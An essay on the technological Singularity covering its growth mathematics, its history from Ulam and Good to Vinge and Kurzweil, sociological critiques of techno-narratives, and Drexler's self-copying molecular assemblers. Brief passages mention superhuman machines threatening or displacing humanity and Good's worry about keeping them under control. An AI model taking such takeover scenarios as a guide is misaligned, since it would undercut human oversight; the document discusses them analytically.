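# The Technological Singularity as a Story about Progress and as a Forecast

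## What "the Singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technological progress transforms human affairs beyond anyone's power to foresee or control. In the best-known version, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and the cycle repeats at a pace no human can follow. A mathematician raised the idea in conversation in the 1950s, science-fiction writers were its main proponents in the 1980s, and popular books brought it to a mass readership in the 2000s. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the Singularity had arrived, and also that it was part of an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Whether those two statements are consistent depends on what "Singularity" means, and writers have used the word for at least three different claims. The differences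 between them are easiest to see in mathematics, where the word comes from.

### Growth that reaches infinity, and growth that does not

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period, like a jar that receives one coin a day. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in each period, like money at compound interest. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets bigger. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) uses 2^t as an example of exponential growth and 1/(1 − t) as an example of hyperbolic growth, where t is time. The table compares these with linear growth from the same starting value.

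| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | – |
| 100 | 101 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | – |

The exponential curve becomes enormous but has a finite value at every date, while the hyperbolic curve has no value at t = 1. The difference comes from their doubling times. The exponential curve takes one unit of time for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. The hyperbolic curve goes from 1 to 2 in half a unit, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, and from 4 to 8 in an eighth. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to exactly 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. The hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 − t), grows at the rate 1/(1 − t)², the square of its own size,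 so its percentage growth rate doubles whenever the curve's value doubles.

Mathematicians call the point t = 1 a singularity. It is a finite-time singularity because it falls at a definite date. Physicists who find one in a model usually conclude that the model stops being valid before that date.

Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning faster than any exponential, without ever reaching infinity. For example, 2^(2^t) has 309 digits at t = 10 and an astronomical number of digits at t = 100, but it is finite at every t. So even good evidence that progress is faster than exponential would not show that it will reach a finite-time singularity.

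### Three claims under one name

On the literal reading, the Singularity is a finite-time singularity, meaning that some measure of intelligence, speed or technology becomes infinite at a particular date. On the explosive reading, progress becomes extremely fast, perhaps thousands of times faster than today, for a limited period before something slows it down. On the horizon reading, there is a point beyond which humans cannot predict what happens.

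The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorted uses of the term in a similar way. His strict sense is divergence to infinity, and his loose sense is rapid change with unpredictable results. Between them he put a core sense, an intelligence explosion in which machines design more intelligent machines. This matches the explosive reading only roughly, because Chalmers defined it by its mechanism and allowed that the rise in intelligence could take decades.

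The explosive reading and the horizon reading do not imply one another. Explosive growth can be predictable. Bacteria in a fresh dish can double every twenty minutes, yet a biologist can say quite accurately when they will run out of food. A slow change, such as the spread of a new religion, can be very hard to foresee. The two readings also need different evidence. Measured rates of progress are relevant to the explosive reading, while the horizon reading depends on an argument about what minds can know about other minds.

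### From a remark to a theory

The word first appears in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on the theory of the first electronic computers, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

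Ulam reported the conversation in one sentence, in his own words, and mentioned neither a mechanism nor intelligent machines. The sentence comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, so even the mood of the remark is uncertain. Von Neumann may have meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. In complex analysis, which he knew well, it is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The singularity of 1/(1 − t) is a less erratic kind called a pole. If von Neumann had this distinction in mind, he meant something closer to unpredictability than to infinity, but Ulam doesn't indicate whether he did.

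The mechanism came from the British statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop that condition, including Chalmers and Walsh, who both quote the passage but stop just before it.

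Good also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine that matched a human, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This was his answer to people who saw no point in an expensive machine that could only match a human. A few years earlier, Good (1962) had already imagined educating a machine with the mind of a "baby Newton", asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor, and getting "an explosive development in science".

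Good's claim is the explosive reading in its purest form. Nothing in his argument becomes infinite, and he drew no curve. The argument also gives a direction and no speed: it shows why each machine might be better than the last, but whether the successive gains grow or shrink depends on equations of self-improvement that he did not write down. On the horizon he was only half committed. He declined to guess what design principles later machines would use, yet he was happy to estimate what the first one would be worth. (His unit was the megakeynes, a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and he added that the sign was uncertain.)

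Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached the name to the mechanism. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was also concerned as a writer, complaining that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the story's world intelligible.

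Ten years later, Vinge gave a fuller account in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a computer might achieve it, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He argued by analogy that everything would then speed up. Natural selection tests solutions in the world over many generations, while humans can test them in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left animals, and they could create their own successors on a still shorter timescale.

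So Vinge held both the explosive and horizon readings, but the horizon mattered more to him. According to a record at Elon University, he told Wired magazine in 1995 that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2001 interview he explained how he differed from von Neumann. Both expected a future that people could not know, but Vinge thought it would be unknowable specifically because the creative force would no longer be human. He had argued in 1993 that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

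This argument for a horizon is weaker than it first seems. A poor chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, people may be unable to understand the methods of superhuman minds but still able to foresee some of the broad consequences. Vinge himself went on to discuss several, including human extinction.

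### Kurzweil's Singularity, which is not infinite

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the idea. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which evolution, and technology as its continuation, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He supported the law with charts of trends from the origin of life to the personal computer.

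Good argued that self-improving machines would start the explosion, whereas Kurzweil thinks the acceleration began billions of years ago and that machine intelligence will allow it to continue once it becomes too fast for human brains. He also expects humans to take part by merging with the machines. Kurzweil cites von Neumann as a forerunner and reads him as saying that progress is exponential, which goes beyond Ulam's sentence.

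By 2024, Kurzweil had come to define the Singularity as the merger of people with computers. *The Singularity is Nearer* describes a transition around 2045 in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in remote computers and multiply their computing power millions of times.

Kurzweil has denied for two decades that he predicts an infinity, though many readers assume he does. The 2005 chapter explains mathematical singularities with the function 1/x but says that technology's growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". At the end of the same book, *Epilogue* (Kurzweil, 2005) estimates that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, or perhaps 10^120 on some speculative theories. It allows that a future civilization might exceed this limit if it learned to create and colonize other universes, which is also speculative. In 2024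 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor and pointed out that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

The metaphor is the event horizon, the surface around a black hole from which no light escapes. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, said so explicitly and dismissed discussions of infinity as irrelevant. His horizon is much less strict than Vinge's. He thinks seeing past it is difficult but possible, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without visiting one, and he expects people to enhance their own minds fast enough to keep up with the change. He therefore firmly holds the explosive reading and a mild version of the horizon reading, but does not hold the literal one.

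He wrote the 2006 piece in answer to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had called the mathematical singularity an illusion. An exponential curve shoots upward on a linear scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Kelly's point counts against the "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's phrase from a year earlier for the place where growth supposedly turns from gradual to explosive. An exponential has no knee, because after seven doublings the curve ahead is the same as before, multiplied by 128.

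Kurzweil accepted that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, and argued that the explosion is in the effects of growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million had the same shape but changed the world. This is a fair reply, but if the Singularity is the stage at which smooth growth starts to overturn ordinary life, the growth curve alone isn't enough to date it. The forecaster also has to say what level of technology would overturn ordinary life, and defend that choice separately.

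### Who does predict an infinity

A few writers have argued for the literal reading. Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as capable as humans take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year on the calendar, the following two take six months, then three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to four, so after four years there have been infinitely many doublings, as in the last column of the table. Chalmers adds that if each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date.

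The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the doublings never stop and that nothing except thinking time delays them. Chalmers notes that the process cannot continue forever under the accepted laws of physics, and he draws the weaker conclusion that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before they reach a limit. Yudkowsky later marked his own article as obsolete. The literal reading has hardly any defenders, and refuting it does not answer the arguments of Good, Vinge or Kurzweil.

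Walsh, writing from the sceptics' side, also observes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential has no mathematical singularity. He calls this a quibble, but it affects what counts as evidence, because even a long record of steady exponential growth does not support a finite-time singularity.

His second quibble is about measurement. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and if it grows exponentially on one scale, it grows linearly on the logarithm of that scale. Both scales describe the same machines equally well. This is a serious difficulty for the explosive reading, because the "explosive" growth could be an artefact of the chosen scale. Measures of effects, such as economic output or the time needed to develop a drug, are safer to use. The literal reading is a little less vulnerable to this problem, because the logarithm of 1/(1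 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 1, though more slowly.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) found three elements that the careful accounts share: acceleration, a discontinuity in history, and superintelligence, or minds far beyond the human level. He also described two scenarios that people often confuse. In one, artificial minds surpass humanity and may threaten it. In the other, humans become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Vinge thought both were possible, while Kurzweil hopes for the second.

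### Two companion technologies

Writers on the Singularity have often described two technologies alongside it. One is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Kurzweil counts on it to let machine intelligence rearrange matter and enter the human brain. Vinge cited its best-known advocate, the engineer Eric Drexler, on how far technical improvement might go.

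Quantum computing uses systems that obey quantum mechanics, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, to do certain calculations in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In popular accounts of the Singularity, it often stands for computing power that will keep growing after ordinary chips reach their limits.

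## How the Singularity works as a story about technology

Companies hire, investors buy shares and governments set research budgets partly according to what they expect engineers to achieve in ten or twenty years. A techno-narrative is a story about where a technology is leading that shapes these expectations and so guides attention, money and research. The Singularity is one of the most ambitious techno-narratives.

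Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied such stories in a field called the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003) pointed out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter especially before a product reaches the market. At that stage nobody can show that the product is useful, so investors have little to go on except its promise.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

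Sociologists now call the basic mechanism the promise-requirement cycle. It comes from Van Lente's (1993) doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, which argued that people convert technological promises into requirements.

Suppose researchers promise a chip that will one day detect cancer in a single drop of blood. According to Joly and Le Renard (2021), a promise like this needs legitimacy and credibility. The audience must believe that the chip would solve an important problem and that the researchers could build it. If a funder believes both, the researchers get a protected space, meaning money and a few years in which nobody expects a finished product.

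The promise then becomes an obligation. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how a vague picture of a possible world leads people to specify particular functions. The researchers must now deliver a device that measures a certain protein at a certain concentration, rather than "a cure for late diagnosis". When the grant runs out, the funder judges the results. Results far from what the researchers promised can still win another round of funding if they are convincing enough, as Audétat (2022) observes in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*; otherwise, the cycle ends.

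Hype about a technology usually ends quietly. Gene therapy lost much of its support around 2000, when results fell short of bold promises. In most such cases, Audétat notes, the field continues with less attention and less money, and nobody is held accountable for the promise. Fraud is an exception, as in the case of the blood-testing company Theranos, whose managers were convicted in court.

The cycle also breaks down in ways that matter for the Singularity. Some fields lose their funding despite delivering results, because investors find the results dull or established companies find them threatening. Others stay funded without a breakthrough, as if they could postpone the obligation forever. A very broad promise can even discourage the work needed to fulfill it. *Dual Dynamics of Promises and Waiting Games* describes this in two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug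 delivery. Open-ended promises worked well in policy debates, but companies hesitated to make specific products because nobody had said what customers would want.

Audétat thinks popularity explains much of what the cycle leaves out. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. Newspapers turned this into a prediction that 47 percent of jobs *would* be automated by 2034, and governments felt pressed to produce AI strategies. A more balanced 2014 report from the Pew Research Center got almost no attention. Audétat did not measure how the figure spread, so this is an informed impression, but it is plausible that striking numbers spread further than careful ones.

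### Moore's Law, a forecast that people worked to fulfil

Some statements help make themselves true. For example, a couple becomes married when a registrar pronounces them married. Sociologists call this performativity, and also use the term more loosely for forecasts that change behaviour in ways that make the forecast more likely to come true.

The standard example in technology is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the period to two years. No chip maker could keep up this pace alone, because each new generation of chips needed new materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies, all ready at about the same time. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. American companies drew up a shared road map in 1994,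 and an international one followed a few years later. Each supplier could look up what it had to have ready and when, and could expect the others to be ready too.

In *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Mody describes Moore's law with a phrase that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used of economics, "an engine, not a camera". Mollick (2006) calls the law a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and found that foreign competition helped convince the industry that it was a fact. He also describes it as a sequence of related laws. This makes its success somewhat less mysterious, since a target is easier to hit if people restate it along the way.

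Moore's Law shows that a shared belief can drive progress for decades, but only within physical limits. The road map brought money and engineers to a problem that physics allowed them to solve, but it could not remove the limit set by the size of atoms. The IEEE, the engineers' association that hosts the current road map, expects the industry to reach the limits of existing semiconductor materials in the 2020s, after half a century of very well-funded effort. The long record of doublings is therefore evidence that a rich industry can keep to a schedule for decades while physics permits, but only weak evidence for a law of nature that will continue by itself.

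### One curve, one date, one transformation

Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English literature, traces how Kurzweil builds a much larger story on Moore's Law. Kurzweil treats the doubling of transistors as the latest stage of his law of accelerating returns. From that single curve, he predicts that one transformation, in about 2045, will end ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human brain.

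The Singularity makes a very good plot because readers have only one cause to follow, the ending is spectacular, and many of them can hope to live to see it. A slowdown in one technology doesn't undermine the story, because the curve is supposed to guarantee a successor. Stephens complains that Kurzweil doesn't need to know what will replace today's chips to be sure that something will.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) calls this extrapolating an extrapolation. One of his examples is the brain-machine interface, a device that lets people send signals to a computer by thought. In 2002 users could send 2 bits per minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts reasoned that if this rate continued, such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020.

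Two measurements can't support that conclusion. A straight line through them gives about 170 bits per minute in 2020, or 22 letters. An exponential curve through the same points gives about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters a minute, which is hundreds of times faster than anyone talks. The data favour neither, so the forecast depends on which curve the forecaster chooses. Nordmann himself objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that sparing them the effort would take a far better understanding of how thoughts relate to events in the brain. Transmission speeds don't show how soon neuroscientists will have that understanding.

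Nordmann also noticed that the reasoning was circular. In 2008 chip makers were worried about whether nanotechnology could extend Moore's Law. Writers on the Singularity assumed that it would, and then applied the exponential curve of Moore's Law to nanotechnology itself. Popular accounts often use quantum computing in the same way. Such mutual support can be sound, since engineers do use computers to design better computers, but somebody has to show independently that at least one of the technologies works as promised.

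Nordmann has an explanation for why experts often don't object to extravagant claims. Scientists are quick to attack such claims in their own discipline. But in a large project that crosses disciplines, a physiologist and an electronics engineer have to trust each other, and everyone involved wants to believe that their contributions will add up to something wonderful. In his words, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". He offers no data on how often this happens, but the Singularity is unusually exposed to the problem because it draws on computing, neuroscience, nanotechnology and economics, and nobody is an expert in all of them.

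His case against acceleration itself is weaker. Nordmann, born in 1956, compares his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. He thinks his own lifetime brought less. One reader replied with a very long list of inventions since 1957, but each of them chose what to include, so neither list measures anything.

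### Between fiction and forecast

Vinge told the story first as fiction and then as a forecast. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a few people wake from suspended animation to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and one of them explains the disappearance by extrapolating exponential trends until they pass beyond human understanding. Seven years later, Vinge made a similar argument at the NASA-sponsored symposium. Stephens finds it difficult to say whether Vinge was speaking there as a scientist or as a novelist.

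Stephens's main criticism is that Vinge and Kurzweil are certain the Singularity will happen but say nobody can know how it will happen or what it will be like. Readers have to fill that gap, and the easiest way is to draw on the present. Kurzweil's transformed world still has intellectual property and business models. Stephens concludes that the Singularity is often closer to a narrative than to a scientific inquiry and works best as a flexible metaphor.

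Being sure of an outcome without knowing the details is not unscientific in itself, as the chess grandmaster example showed. But people expect the grandmaster to win because grandmasters have won so many games before. No Singularity has happened before, so confidence that one will happen must have another basis.

Novelists have sometimes been more critical of the Singularity than forecasters have. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), humanity's machine descendants take the inner planets apart for computing power and drive ordinary people out of the solar system. Such civilizations eventually decay because they can't move information fast enough. The novel includes physical limits and economic losers, which makes it more realistic than forecasts that leave them out.

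### Salvation and magic

A character in a 1999 novel by Ken MacLeod dismisses the Singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a joke critics have repeated since. Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of the age.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which *In Algorithms We Trust* (Schradle, 2020) summarizes. He compared Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers of the first and second centuries. Both groups felt trapped in weak and mortal bodies, and both expected a radically different world in which people would have new bodies. Moravec thought that minds would move into computers and that a future cosmic intelligence might resurrect the dead. Geraci suggested that apocalyptic language wins public enthusiasm, which brings in research money.

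Schradle disagrees about funding, arguing that neither Kurzweil nor Marvin Minsky, another of the researchers in question, needed prophecy to fund his work. Kurzweil made his name with software that recognizes text and speech, and Minsky built an early neural network machine in 1951 and ran a famous laboratory. This answers a claim about their motives, but a vision can attract funding even if its author doesn't need it. Schradle himself mentions that William Sims Bainbridge, who expected AI-based research to displace religion, directed money from the US National Science Foundation to Moravec and his institute.

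Schradle proposes that people think about AI and quantum computing magically. He takes his definition of magic from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who held that in religion people treat nature as if it were human, while in magic they treat certain human actions as if they were part of how nature works. A person who believes that writing the right program will remake the cosmos is thinking magically in this sense. Schradle adds that users of both technologies see the inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. He gives the example of Deep Patient, a system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that predicted illnesses better than earlier methods, although nobody knew which patterns it had found.

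The comparison captures the mood of much writing about technology, but it goes too far as an account of the technologies themselves, because people can test a process they don't understand. Doctors, for example, can compare a system's predictions with what later happens to the patients and stop using it if it does badly. Schradle also describes Kurzweil's Singularity as a single networked consciousness, which is closer to Moravec's vision than to the period of very rapid change that Kurzweil defined in 2005. The religious reading fits some versions of the Singularity much better than others. It hardly fits Good's, since he offered no immortality and worried about whether people could control the machine.

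### Transformationalists and sceptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the disagreement by asking why some people expect advanced AI to transform society at all, leaving aside whether it will be good or bad. They call these people transformationalists. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable.

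Fisher and Severini's example of the weak kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2009 that a posthuman future requires current trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible. He considered both likely but not certain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the old story still influenced the survey results. In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. People who attend such conferences and answer such questions probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

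Sceptics can also be divided into weak and strong. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but prefer a different curve. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Fisher and Severini are as critical of him as they are of Kurzweil. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected adoption to level off at about 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over such long periods. Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

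According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps, and technical knowledge can't settle any of them. One is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether people could recognize it. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Searle's argument matters less to the explosive reading than Fisher and Severini suggest, because I. J. Good defined his machine by what it could do. A program that designs better chips will speed up computing whether or not it understands them.

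The camps also disagree about how much history forecasters should study. Kurzweil starts at the beginning of the universe, while most economists start a few decades ago. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities, where historians and social scientists largely ignored the very long view, so its enthusiasts developed their own vocabulary and methods without much criticism.

The remaining disagreement is about the direction of progress, which Fisher and Severini picture as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. In a stagnating world, bottlenecks multiply faster than people can remove them. In a steady-state world, innovations keep pace with bottlenecks. In a Singularity world, innovations pull ahead, and each one makes the next easier. The name "Singularity" overstates this last case, because the model doesn't require growth to become extremely fast, let alone infinite.

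Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. This is plainly right for the strong version, but the weak version is compatible with doubt about the answers. Someone who gave the three favourable answers probabilities of 80, 70 and 50 percent, and treated them as independent, would give all three together a probability of 28 percent. The outcome would then be far from inevitable but still much too likely to ignore.

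### How technology leaders tell it

Fisher and Severini also describe how belief in the story could make it come true. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman machines would be so great that competitors would do anything to build them first. A company that considers advanced AI inevitable has a reason to hurry, and when it hurries, its rivals have a reason to hurry too. Fisher and Severini write that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This resembles the Moore's Law road map, except that chip makers were coordinating while AI companies are racing.

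The people running these companies have helped spread the story. In 2021 Sam Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. The essay follows a familiar plot in which AI helps scientists build better AI, the profits pay for more data centres, and robots eventually build other robots. He expected intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", a phrase the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had used about electricity in 1954.

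But Altman changed the ending by describing progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical to people facing forward and flat to people looking back. This is close to Kelly's objection that an exponential has no special point, except that Altman used it to reassure. Anyone can check in 2045 whether Kurzweil's Singularity has arrived, but there is no such date for one that has already begun and has no single tipping point, as Altman said again in July 2026. The essay's narrower predictions are easier to check. He thought that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

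In *The Singularity Cult*, the science writer Horgan (2025) quotes Altman as saying that once there is a really powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change "will not be particularly difficult". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said that unless people move into space, they will have to limit population and energy use. In Joly and Le Renard's terms, both remarks give the technology legitimacy, but not credibility, by presenting it as the answer to a problem that everyone recognizes. Horgan objects that AI's data centres are making the climate problem worse.

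When Horgan debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008, he thought the Singularity was a harmless joke. He now takes it seriously, because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the richest people in the world have adopted the idea and the US government listens to them. He is alarmed mostly by their influence. He still calls the Singularity a pseudoscientific fantasy, and he points to cancer, mental illness and the mind-body problem as areas where science has made too little progress.

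### What a resemblance to myth proves

Horgan's remarks about slow progress are evidence against the forecast, but his use of the word "cult" is not. If a forecast resembles a myth, that helps explain why people like it, but it can still be true even if they like it for bad reasons.

Past visions of the future show that a story's form is a poor guide to whether it will come true. Audétat recalls that between the 1960s and the 1980s many people expected energy to become steadily cheaper until it was free and unlimited. This prediction had the same form as the Singularity story, and it was wrong. He also recalls H. G. Wells's 1914 novel in which bombs made with atomic science devastate the world. Ten years later, Wells said that practical uses of that science might be centuries away. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933, and it encouraged him in his work on atomic energy. The bombs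 existed by 1945. The novel was closer to the truth than Wells's considered opinion, and it may have helped a little to bring about what it described.

People who ridicule predictions about technology are sometimes wrong too. In 1983 the US military research agency DARPA imagined autonomous vehicles that could carry out attacks, and critics called the idea a fantasy. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such weapons now exist, at least for use against targets that are easy to identify, such as ships and tanks.

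The comparison with religion can still be useful to a critic. If people would believe in the Singularity whatever the evidence, because it offers them immortality or raises money for their company, then an outsider can learn very little from their belief. This is a good reason to discount confident statements from people with a stake in the Singularity, and to ask who answered a survey and which studies newspapers didn't report. But it doesn't justify discounting a measurement such as a chip's speed, which doesn't depend on what the engineer who tested it hopes will happen in 2045.

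Müller himself notices the religious undertones, and complains that Kurzweil and Bostrom treat intelligence as a single quantity without examining the idea much. He nevertheless thinks the Singularity deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely, because the consequences would be enormous and the sceptics might be mistaken. This is reasonable, but the same argument would justify discussing any story with large enough stakes. Nor can we use it to decide how much attention a story deserves, and Nordmann and Horgan both think the Singularity already takes too much attention away from existing problems.

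How much attention the Singularity deserves depends on how likely it is, and the evidence on that is better than Fisher and Severini allow. They treat the race between innovations and bottlenecks as a matter of outlook, yet they cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That result is evidence against the Singularity, and data showing that AI had reversed the decline would be evidence for it, regardless of what the people reporting the data think of Kurzweil or hope will happen.

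## Nanotechnology and the promise of self-copying machines

In the Singularity story, molecular nanotechnology turns designs into objects quickly. An AI system might design a better jet engine in an afternoon, but people would still need months to cast the parts, assemble them and run the engine until something broke. If a machine could build any design atom by atom, and could also copy itself, those months might shrink to hours, and fast research would then change the physical world quickly too.

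Kurzweil relies heavily on this step. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, pollution and disease and to lengthen life. Richard Jones, a British physicist and long-standing critic, called the technology a central part of Kurzweil's package in *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post on his blog, Soft Machines. He accepted that somebody could construct a Singularity without it.

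### Feynman's talk and Drexler's assembler

Histories of nanotechnology usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) described the problem of "manipulating and controlling things on a small scale" and said that in principle an enormous amount could be done. The talk's influence is less clear. In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, Toumey (2008) asks whether it led scientists to do things they would not have done otherwise, or whether later writers read the new field back into it.

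The engineer Eric Drexler laid out the promise in detail in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described a molecular assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the design. A box about a million atoms in size supports a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader runs along a molecular tape, a polymer whose bumps encode instructions like the holes in a punched card. The reader's signals move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and for building material. The arm carries each piece of material to its place on the unfinished product, where it bonds chemically on contact.

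Drexler later worked out particular reactions. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) illustrates one in which the tool ends in a highly reactive carbon atom. The arm pushes this atom into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. A double bond still ties the atom to the tool, so the arm twists by 90 degrees to break one half of that bond and then pulls away to break the other. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis because a machine controls where the reaction happens, instead of letting molecules drift until they collide, as they do in an ordinary flask.

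Small size should also make the arm fast. Because it is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, Drexler reckoned it could move back and forth about fifty million times as often. But he assumed only a million operations per second, roughly the rate of a fast enzyme, a protein that speeds up chemical reactions in living cells.

### A billion atoms in a thousand seconds

An assembler with a tape reader, chemical processors, extra arms and a small computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. Drexler assumed a billion, to be safe. If it assembled a million atoms per second, the system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

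Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Every copy also makes copies, so the number of machines doubles each round, and one machine becomes 2^36, or about 68.7 billion. If only the original machine made copies, it would produce 36 in the same time.

These 69 billion machines would still be hard to see. Each one's billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-14 grams, so together the machines would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Thirty more doublings, a little over eight hours, would bring them to a ton and a half. By 38 hours from the start they would outweigh the Earth, so the doubling has to stop long before that. The growth is exponential, so it has no finite-time singularity.

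The copying time depends on several things that Drexler's calculation leaves out or assumes, such as feedstock. Drexler pictured his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, which somebody would have to make, purify and keep delivering as demand doubled every 17 minutes. The mixture would also have to supply the energy.

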